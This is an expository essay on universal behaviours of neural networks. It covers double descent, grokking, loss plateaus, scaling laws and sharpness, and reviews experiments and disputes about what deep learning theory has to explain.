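# Universal behaviours of neural networks and what they ask deep learning theory to explain

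## What it means for networks to behave alike

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Training changes those settings step by step until the function does well on a set of examples. Deep learning is the training of networks whose computations run through several layers. Engineers build networks in many different ways and train them on pictures, text, sound and protein sequences, yet the results often have a good deal in common. Curves recorded from different networks take the same shape, one equation fits many of these curves, and sometimes the networks compute nearly the same thing. A behaviour that recurs across networks differing in architecture, data or training method is a universal behaviour. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give such behaviours as one of five reasons to think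 that a mathematical theory of training is coming.

### A network and its training

On a clock with 97 hours, moving the hand forward b hours from hour a brings it to an hour c, which mathematicians write as c = a + b (mod 97). A table of all the sums has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this sort. They used a random fraction of the cells as training examples and tested whether the trained network could fill in the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 5 as the neighbour of 4, and the network has to learn any order among the hours from the training examples.

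We can write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, a pair of hours, and θ is the list of adjustable parameters, or weights. The output is a score for each of the 97 possible answers. The layers between input and output each multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the products and pass the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture is the arrangement of these computations. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over all parts of an image. A transformer, the architecture used in today's language models and in *Grokking*, has a mechanism called attention that mixes information between positions in a sequence.

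The loss measures how badly the network does. For the clock, a usual choice is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct hour. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 97 hours has a loss of log 97, about 4.6, and a perfect one has a loss of 0. The average over the training cells is the training loss, and the average over the held-back cells is the test loss. Many experimenters plot error or accuracy instead, with the same split. Training and test loss can differ greatly. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on one of their harder tables, built from x³ + xy² + y, memorised the training cells but never generalised to the others in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table to train on.

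Nobody has a formula for the best θ; *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the search as a high-dimensional problem with no closed-form solution. Practitioners use gradient descent instead. At each step the computer works out the gradient, ∇L, which lists for every parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. It then moves every parameter the other way:

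θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. If the slope for some weight is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.2. Full-batch gradient descent computes the slopes from all the training examples, whereas the more common stochastic gradient descent estimates them from a small random batch. Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the rule with decay as θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η∇L(θ), so with λ = 0.001 each step also shrinks every weight by 0.1%.

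The weights' starting values, or initialisation, are normally small random numbers. They can't all be zero. In *learning mechanics*, an interview with Simon and Kunin that the AI company Imbue published alongside their paper, Kunin explains that the slope for one weight depends on the values of the others, so if every weight were zero, every slope would be zero too and training would never change the weights.

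A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. The transformer in *Grokking* had about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols. Half of the clock table is about 4,700 cells, so the network had about 85 parameters for each training example. An overparameterised network can often fit the training cells even if somebody has scrambled the answers. A low training loss does not, by itself, show how well the network will perform on other cells, because many settings of θ fit the training cells but produce different answers on the rest.

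### Three surprises

In double descent, test error falls as a network grows, rises near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the network can only just fit every training example), and then falls again. The same pattern can appear as training gets longer. Classical statistics had led people to expect that past a certain size a model would overfit and keep getting worse. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) summarizes this conventional wisdom as "larger models are worse."

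Grokking occurs when a network starts to perform well on test data long after it has learned the training data almost perfectly. In Power and colleagues' most dramatic run, a network learning division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do the same on the held-out entries of the division table. Practitioners were used to seeing, at most, small gains after the test loss stopped improving.

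A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes before it drops. Using a task whose answer they knew in advance, Barak and colleagues showed that the weights moved steadily towards the solution during the plateau, even though the flat curve made it look as if the network was learning nothing.

### Four strengths of likeness

To call two training runs alike, one has to say what differed between them. Simon and colleagues break a run down into architecture, data, task and learning rule, which includes the initialisation and settings such as η. An experimenter knows all of these exactly and can record every weight at every step. They argue that the difficulty comes from how complicated the interaction of these parts is. Because so much can be recorded, there are many things to compare, and "these networks behave alike" can mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest: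 they show the same pattern, follow the same formula, yield the same number, or reach the same solution.

Double descent follows the same pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues trained models of increasing size from three architectures. Plain convolutional networks and ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) classified small photographs, and transformers translated sentences. In all three, test error can fall, rise and fall again as the models get larger, but the curves are only loosely similar. The peak moves towards larger models when there are more training examples or more wrong labels among them, and for ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, it flattens into a plateau when the labels are clean. Many different equations produce a curve with a bump, so the shared shape is not enough to identify which one applies.

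The standard example of networks sharing a formula is the neural scaling law. Within a family of architectures, the test loss falls roughly as a power of the network's size, the amount of data, or the amount of computation. For size, the simplest form is L ≈ A·N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters and A and b are fitted constants. Sharing this equation is a stronger similarity than sharing the shape of a curve, but the constants can still differ. Simon and colleagues report that researchers mostly trace the exponent b to structure in the data, that architecture and optimiser may affect it too, and that no theory yet predicts it reliably in realistic settings. Without the exponent, the formula can't tell a laboratory how large a network to build. To take two illustrative values, halving the loss requires about a thousand times as many parameters if b = 0.1, and about a million times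 as many if b = 0.05.

Claims that different networks arrive at the same number are rarer. One such number involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, which is the top eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2021 experiment by Cohen and co-workers, who trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent at several learning rates η. Each time, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. With η = 0.01, that is 200 for all three architectures. The 2 comes from the arithmetic of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, not from a fit to data. If the bowl's sharpness exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

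Even an agreement this exact does not show that the networks have become the same inside. Sharpness is a single number that summarizes a loss surface with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and the value it settles at depends on the learning rate η. Two networks trained with the same η could therefore settle at the same sharpness even if one sorts photographs and the other does a completely different task.

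The strongest claim is that networks reach the same solution, meaning that they learn nearly the same function or nearly the same representation. A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a network produces for an input. Simon and colleagues point to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image. Given identical noise, a convolutional network and a transformer produced nearly identical images. The two networks had therefore learned nearly the same function, but they may have computed it differently. In the clock example, two networks that fill in all 9,409 cells correctly compute the same function on every input, whatever mechanism each one uses. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition data had learned quite separate internal circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations*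 (2025) disputes this. It derives equations for the activations and concludes that all the architectures it covers arrange them on the same class of manifold, roughly a curved surface within the space of possible activations. The disagreement is about what happens inside the networks, and probably in part about how much two mechanisms may differ in detail before they count as two.

Networks can also be only partly alike. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) finds some dimensions that recur across many differently built vision models and others that are specific to one model.

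A stronger claim that networks behave alike does not always imply the weaker ones. Barak and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the input is a string of +1s and −1s and the correct label is the product of the entries at a few positions that the network has to discover. In nearly all of their architectures, the error first stayed on a long plateau. In two fully connected networks with polynomial units, it fell from the start along a roughly straight line. Successful runs of both kinds ended with perfect accuracy on a large test batch, so the networks reached the same function by different curves. Claims about what networks learn and claims about how they learn it therefore need separate evidence.

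### The claim, and what it rests on

The claim to test is that theorists should look to behaviour shared across systems to decide what to explain. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), an introduction for newcomers to the field, says that no simple theory will cover every choice of architecture, dataset and training setting, because there are too many. But if many systems do the same thing, Simon and colleagues reason, their behaviour should depend mainly on the features they share, and a theory can leave out the rest. Kunin makes the converse point in the Imbue interview, saying that without some universality every model would need its own theory. The reasoning has a well-known precedent in physics, where very different materials can behave alike at large scales. It contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a shared behaviour probably has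 a simple explanation. The second is that shared behaviours most deserve explaining, and there is an ongoing dispute over whether the famous puzzles are edge cases of little practical importance.

The section on universal phenomena in Simon and colleagues' paper relies on three kinds of evidence. First, convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on vision tasks when computing power, data and training recipe match. Second, different datasets share statistical patterns. For example, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra. Third, networks with different initialisations, architectures or even types of input learn similar representations. The paper discusses double descent, grokking and plateaus elsewhere, not as part of this evidence. It briefly mentions double descent as something that simplified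 linear models reproduce, and lists grokking among the topics that interpretability researchers have studied. It discusses learning in steps at more length, under solvable models, and covers scaling laws and sharpness in a section on empirical laws.

These behaviours fall into two groups, surprising puzzles and everyday regularities, and evidence for one group does not support the other. A puzzle is notable because it contradicts an expectation, so it depends partly on what people expected, whereas a regularity is notable because it recurs. Nobody is surprised that a larger network has a lower loss, but it is still remarkable that the loss follows a power law. The two groups also tend to appear in different settings. Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent most strongly when some of the training labels were wrong. Power and colleagues found grokking typical when the training set was close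 to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all; with more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together. Scaling laws describe the ordinary training of large models. If grokking proved to be confined to small tables, the evidence for scaling laws would be unaffected. And if the similarity of representations proved to be an artefact of how researchers measure it, which Simon and colleagues treat as an open problem, the second descent in test error would still need explaining.

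New evidence can shift the boundary between the groups. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that during the plateau the output repeats itself and the internal states for different symbols become nearly parallel. They found both effects again early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models. This brings a laboratory puzzle closer to ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether large language models also go through the plateau itself, with the sudden drop in loss at the end.

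## Experiments that vary model size and data: double descent

The textbook expectation that double descent upset comes from the bias–variance trade-off. Suppose we draw many training sets of the same size from the same source, fit the same kind of model to each, and collect every fitted model's prediction at one input. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true value. The variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error the pieces add up:

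expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the true value is 10, and ignore the noise, which no model could predict. The expected squared error is then the squared bias plus the variance. A rigid model whose predictions average 8, with a standard deviation of 1, has an error of 4 + 1 = 5. A very flexible model might average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, for an error of 0 + 9 = 9. A model between the two, averaging 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, has the lowest error of the three, 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. In the textbook account, bias falls and variance rises as models grow, so test error follows a U-shaped curve, and the modeller looks for the model size at its lowest point.

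The bias-variance decomposition is a theorem, so experiments on neural networks cannot refute it. But predicting a U-shaped test error curve also requires assuming that variance keeps rising with model size, and experiments can show that assumption to be false.

### The curve and its prehistory

For years, practitioners had trained networks large enough to reach zero training error, which textbooks warned against, and the networks predicted well on new data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed that the textbooks' U-shaped curve and the practitioners' results were two parts of a longer curve, which they named double descent.

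Their clearest case uses random Fourier features, in effect a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training chooses only the output weights. They fitted such models to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Below 10,000 features, the test error followed the U. At 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every example, the error peaked and the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

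Past the threshold, infinitely many sets of output weights fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues always chose the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding features makes more solutions possible, so the smallest norm goes down and the fitted function gets smoother. In a demonstration with ten data points and a related kind of random feature, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. Smoothness helps only if the true pattern is smooth, as it seemed to be in the image, speech and text collections they tried.

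They also trained both layers of small fully connected networks on 4,000 digits in ten classes. Each digit gives the network ten output values to match, so the threshold came at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. To get a clean curve, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. When every network started from random weights, the results varied much more, but the double descent was still visible. By the same count, a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many networks trained on ImageNet had fewer, so even a very large network can be on the classical side of the peak.

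Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have missed the curve because the peak is narrow and common habits such as stopping training early hide it. But some researchers had seen it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A brief prehistory of double descent*, a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper, pointed out that plots of error against the number of features were already called feature curves. Duin had drawn such curves for real data, and they looked much like the new ones. Skurichina and Duin had improved a linear classifier at the peak by adding random features. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation of a peak to 1989, in a linear classifier whose error rose as the number of training examples approached the number of input dimensions. These earlier results show that the behaviour is more widespread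 than Belkin's experiments alone would suggest, and that an explanation can't rest on anything peculiar to deep networks.

### Deep networks, larger and longer trained

Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether modern deep networks behave this way, using the three architectures introduced in the previous section. They varied the size of each architecture with a single number. In the ResNets and the plain five-layer convolutional networks, the first convolutional stage has k filters, and later stages have 2k, 4k and 8k. Setting k = 64 gives the standard ResNet18 and a plain network with about 1.56 million parameters. For the translation transformers, they varied the length of the vector that represents each word or word fragment.

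Training was long, with 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets, typically 500,000 gradient steps for the plain networks, and 80,000 steps for the transformers. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. In many runs the experimenters added label noise by replacing up to 20% of the correct labels with random wrong ones before training and keeping these fixed throughout. The table gives the main results that Nakkiran and colleagues list.

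| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as model grows | Peak as training lengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | none | no (plateau) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | plain convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | plain convolutional, SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
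| CIFAR-100 | plain convolutional, SGD | none | yes | no |
| Translation | transformer | none | yes | no |

When trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain networks did show a peak in test error across model sizes on clean CIFAR-10. So a peak across model sizes does not require corrupted labels, though on the easier image task it may depend on the optimiser. The peak over training time, however, never appeared in these experiments without added label noise.

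That peak depends on model size as well. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of the smallest ResNets fell steadily throughout training. In medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the data by the end, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large ones it fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the final test error could be lower than the first minimum, so stopping when the error began to rise could give a worse network. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) similarly reports that, among convolutional networks trained with 20% wrong labels, only those past the width needed to interpolate the data went through double descent during training.

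To put model size and training time on one axis, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity. For a training procedure T, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training, it is

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T, trained on n examples, has an average training error of at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" sets ε, the highest training error that counts as fitting the data, at 0.1. If a training procedure can fit at most 20,000 noisily labelled photographs within that limit, its effective model complexity is 20,000. Training for longer might raise the complexity to 50,000 without changing the number of parameters. The paper's hypothesis is that any change that raises the complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set. When the two are close, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

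The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from interventions. Label noise makes the training set harder to fit, and so does data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture. Both should move the threshold towards larger models, and in both cases the peak moved with it. Varying weight decay at a fixed model size produced a similar curve. A peak that follows the threshold under several different manipulations is unlikely to be a coincidence.

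The hypothesis is imprecise, however, as its proposers acknowledge. They chose ε by rule of thumb, had no definition of "well below" or "well above", and did not know what determines the width of the critical region. Inside that region the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall, so the plateau on clean CIFAR-10 is as consistent with it as a peak. It predicts where odd behaviour may occur, but not how large the effect will be.

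"Deep Double Descent" suggests informally that, at the threshold, effectively only one function the model can learn fits the training data, and fitting even a few wrong labels makes that function worse everywhere. A larger model has many such functions to choose from, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels with little harm elsewhere. An experiment with voting supports this explanation. Five ResNets were each trained on a separate random draw of wrong labels, and their most common answer was used as the prediction. Voting averages out differences between networks, so it should help most where variance is high, and it helped most near the threshold.

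### How more data can hurt

Adding training examples shifts the peak in test error towards larger models, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that extra examples also lower the error curve as a whole. More data therefore reduces test error at most model sizes, but can increase it for a model that the peak moves onto.

The random-feature model shows this clearly because its threshold lies where the number of examples equals the number of features. Suppose a model has 1,000 features. With 500 examples, it has twice as many weights as labels to fit, so it can fit them with a small-norm solution. With 1,000 examples, there is generally only one exact solution, however large its norm, and the test error peaks. With many more examples than features, the model can no longer fit every error in the labels, and the test error falls again. *More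 Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in ordinary linear regression.

In deep networks, the clearest case of more data hurting comes from transformers translating German into English. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 examples gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of model sizes, where even four times as many examples brought no improvement. Both results come from training to completion. When the experimenters stopped each run at its best point, they found no setting in which more data hurt, though they knew of no reason to rule one out.

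### What strengthens the peak and what removes it

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms the effect of label noise, but concludes that a peak at the threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning. Experimenters still add noise to make the peak appear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, corrupts 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and switches off weight decay to reproduce the peak over training time in a ResNet18, and includes an uncorrupted run for comparison.

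Nakkiran and colleagues argue that wrong labels stand in for something more general, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model can easily express. If a deterministic rule scrambled the labels so intricately that no network of the given kind could detect it, the network would behave exactly as if the errors were random. Yet the data would strictly contain no noise, since anyone who knew the rule could predict every label. The peaks on CIFAR-100 with clean labels fit this view if a hundred classes are harder to express than ten. However, the argument rests on a thought experiment and doesn't establish how much mismatch ordinary training data contain.

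Early stopping usually removes the peak. The hypothesis about effective model complexity predicts this, because a run that stops before it has fitted the training set never reaches the threshold. The one exception was ResNets on clean CIFAR-100, which kept a peak across model sizes even with optimal early stopping.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, has been the subject of more exact work. In linear regression the usual form is ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared norm of the coefficients to the loss. Weight decay does a similar job in networks. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with the best λ, more data never raises the expected test error, provided the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the true relation is linear. They prove a similar result for models of growing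 size. In the case of more data, the best penalty has a simple formula:

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

Here d is the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the noise, and ‖β‖² the squared norm of the true coefficients. In their example, with d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, the best λ is 125 for any number of training examples. Without a penalty, the same regression shows double descent.

They then trained the five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for a million steps, with clean labels and many strengths of weight decay. The test error peaked when there was little or no decay, but the peak largely disappeared with the best decay for each model size. The best value differed between sizes, so using one weak setting for a whole family of models may still produce a peak. Tuning does not always work, even in principle. They constructed a regression problem with two inputs, one of them rare and very noisy,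 in which the best-tuned ridge regression has an expected error below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two.

Large networks still perform well when tuning removes the peak. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) likewise treats the peak at the threshold and the lack of overfitting in very large networks as independent phenomena, which several earlier studies had observed separately. The name "double descent" covers both, but a complete explanation of the peak could still leave the success of very large networks unexplained.

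### Which quantity belongs on the horizontal axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression. They accepted the curves but objected to plotting them against parameter count, which they argued combines different ways of making a model bigger.

Decision trees show the problem most clearly. A tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training answers in each leaf. Belkin's group began by increasing the number of leaves. With 10,000 training digits, a tree can have at most 10,000 leaves, and it often stops growing earlier because every leaf already holds digits of only one class. To add more parameters, they averaged increasing numbers of fully grown trees. The horizontal axis therefore shows the number of leaves up to the threshold and the number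 of trees beyond it.

Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, the error curve was U-shaped or L-shaped as leaves increased. With the number of leaves fixed, the error fell and levelled off as trees increased. A peak appeared only when they joined the two curves end to end, and they could move or remove it by switching from leaves to trees at a different point. In linear regression the switch is harder to spot. Once there are more features than examples, the number of coefficients that the data determine stops growing, and extra features only improve the set of directions in which the model is fitted. They could shift this peak away from the point where the number of features equals the number of examples, and could make several peaks by switching back and forth between adding coefficients and improving the directions.

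They also proposed a better axis. All of these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers. If sᵢ(x) is the weight on training answer i for a new input x, the effective number of parameters is

p = n × (the average over new inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)²)

Consider an idealised tree with one training example in each of 10,000 leaves. For each new input, it copies one example's answer, so one weight is 1, the rest are 0, and p = 10,000. If we average ten such trees, and they copy ten different examples for each new input, the ten weights of 1/10 have squares that sum to 0.1, so p = 1,000. Real trees often copy the same examples, which makes the drop smaller, but a model with ten times the raw parameters can still have far fewer effective ones. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p, the second descent moved back toward lower p, and the curve was U-shaped for all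 three methods.

Effective model complexity and p can therefore move in opposite directions as the model grows past the threshold. Effective model complexity, which measures how much training data a procedure can fit, keeps rising. Meanwhile p, which is higher when each new prediction depends on fewer training labels, falls. If complexity is measured by p, test error can still follow the textbook U-shaped curve.

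An engineer could reasonably reply that the curve against parameter count is the one that matters when deciding whether to widen a network slightly, and that this curve may have a bump in it. Engineers choose a network's width or number of layers rather than p, which they can calculate only from the fitted model and the inputs it will face. More parameters also take more memory and computing time. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly warn that when a model can only just fit its training set, small changes to its size or regularisation may have unexpected effects. The curve is therefore useful, but the objection to treating it as a refutation of the trade-off still stands.

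It is less clear how far the objection applies to deep learning. Curth and colleagues limited themselves to methods other than deep networks. When an experimenter widens a ResNet, only the width changes throughout, with no visible switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees, though there could be a hidden one, as in linear regression. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measurement of effective parameters to networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) compares a ResNet-18 with a linear model that shows the same double descent. It observes that past the peak, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning that they can be specified with a shorter description. That agrees with Curth and colleagues' view that more parameters can make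 a model simpler, though it uses a different measure of simplicity.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) doubts parameter count as a measure and adds a practical objection. It notes that the double descent peak should not be expected under common training practices such as early stopping, and connects this with the peak's general absence from published scaling studies. Other researchers are still extending the range of systems studied. For example, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines image generators.

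### How strong the likeness is

After these further experiments, double descent still counts as a shared pattern, as it did in the previous section. It appears in an unusually wide range of models, from linear classifiers and forests to ResNets and transformers, but not in every case. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites theoretical work in which a classifier closely related to the support vector machine, a standard method of the 1990s, shows no double descent on certain problems.

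The rule for where the peak lies becomes less exact as the models get more realistic. With random features, the peak lies where the number of features equals the number of examples. In Belkin's two-layer networks, it appeared where the number of parameters was near the number of examples times the number of classes. For a ResNet or a transformer, nobody can predict the location from a count, so experimenters have to train the models and see which ones can barely fit the data. The height and width of the peak vary with the labels, the optimiser and the regularisation, and no equation fitted to one family of deep networks has predicted them for another.

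## Long training on small tasks: grokking

In the photograph experiments, test error fell for a second time late in training only when some of the labels were wrong. The tables that Power and colleagues used contain no wrong entries, yet their networks improved far later. In the million-step division run described earlier, the network trained on half of the table, about 4,660 of its 9,312 entries, and showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000. Its test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. Stopping the run when the test loss began to rise would have left a network hardly better than guessing.

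### Less data, longer wait

The network was a transformer with two layers of four attention heads each. Power and colleagues took their most careful measurements of its delayed generalisation on another table, which gives the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in turn. When they trained on 25–30% of that table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% makes reaching that accuracy take five to eight times as long. The network still fit the training examples in 1,000 to 10,000 steps and, if anything, took fewer steps with less data.

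Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried. Compared with most of the alternatives, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise within 100,000 steps. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less, so a preference for small weights can't be the only reason weight decay works. Random noise in the updates helped too, and the learning rate had to lie within a tenfold range. They left weight decay out of the famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin, so anyone who considers weight decay essential to grokking has to explain that run.

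### The addition algorithm inside one network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one grokked network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

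The network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, it places the hour a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Going once round the clock then means turning through k full circles, so hours that differ by 113 land in the same place. The input layer stores the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention heads and the layer after them combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

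cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other hour, though sometimes only slightly. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 on this clock, but with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from several values of k, called its key frequencies, which in this case were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score only about 1.4.

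A sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Because that fit could be a coincidence, Nanda and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. When they removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 hours.

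Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, and it measures how well the algorithm already works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

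The excluded and restricted losses divide the run into three phases. Up to step 1,400, the network memorised, and the excluded loss fell along with the training loss. From step 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one computation. From step 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution and the test loss dropped suddenly. The network had already learned to add by then, but the memorised solution had been interfering with its answers on unseen pairs.

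*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reports a related account by Varma and co-workers. In this account, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay, and one uses its weights more efficiently than the other. Varma and co-workers used the account to predict correctly that a grokked network can lose its test accuracy and that delayed generalisation can stop partway.

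The same survey notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is one such measure, because computing it requires the final key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random weights, and the key frequencies differed in each. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400, but they formed the circuit and cleaned up at different times, which no measure predicted.

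Grokking also occurred only in a narrow range of settings. When trained on 60% or more of the table, the network generalised without delay, and when trained on 20% or less, it had not generalised after 40,000 steps. On a clock with 401 hours, a network trained on 30% of the pairs generalised immediately at every strength of weight decay tested. On a clock with 53 hours, the network never generalised with a weight decay of 1, but grokked with a weight decay of 5.

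### Why the jump looks so steep

Most plots of grokking show accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if the correct hour has the highest score. Suppose a network divides its probability on an unseen pair between the right answer and one wrong one. If the right answer's share grows from 1% to 45%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but the accuracy stays at zero. A further rise to 55% lowers the loss by only 0.2 but raises the accuracy to one. When thousands of pairs cross the halfway mark at about the same time, the accuracy curve rises sharply, even though the probabilities have been changing for much longer. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* cites Kumar and co-workers' observation that grokking looks less remarkable in ordinary loss plots.

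A logarithmic time axis also makes the improvement look later and more sudden. In the division run, the climb from almost no generalisation to near-perfect accuracy lasted from about step 100,000 to nearly step one million, around nine tenths of the run.

Neither point removes the delay between fitting and generalising, which also appears in the loss. In Power and colleagues' experiments, test loss was still rising long after the network had fitted the training set, and in Nanda and colleagues' network it dropped abruptly. Only measures built from knowledge of the mechanism showed steady progress, so the steepness of the change depends largely on what the experimenter plots.

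### Images, film reviews and molecules

Because the first examples of grokking came from transformers, some researchers suspected that the architecture caused it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts how examples in other networks soon ruled this out. It is harder to settle whether grokking depends on arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with three other kinds of data, but only by changing the usual training setup.

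They began with a theory about the size of the weights. Let w be the norm of all the weights together, and suppose that networks generalise best near some value w_c. If a network starts well above w_c, it quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. The training loss is then almost zero and so is its gradient, which leaves weight decay as the only force at work. With decay of strength γ, the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−γt) from its starting value w₀, so it reaches w_c after a time

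t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

According to this formula, halving the weight decay doubles the wait. In a transformer learning modular addition, this inverse relation held over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay. It also held in a fully connected network learning handwritten digits, for decays between about 0.1 and 1, but with very weak decay the network generalised sooner than predicted.

Liu and colleagues produced grokking on the MNIST digits by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. For film reviews, they trained a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, on 1,000 examples with starting weights six times the usual size. It fitted its examples within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. To predict a property of small molecules, they used 200 examples and tripled the starting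 weights, and the test loss fell sharply around step 10,000. None of the three tasks showed grokking with standard starting weights. The molecule run had no weight decay, so something else must have moved the network to a better solution, which Liu and colleagues infer was an implicit regulariser.

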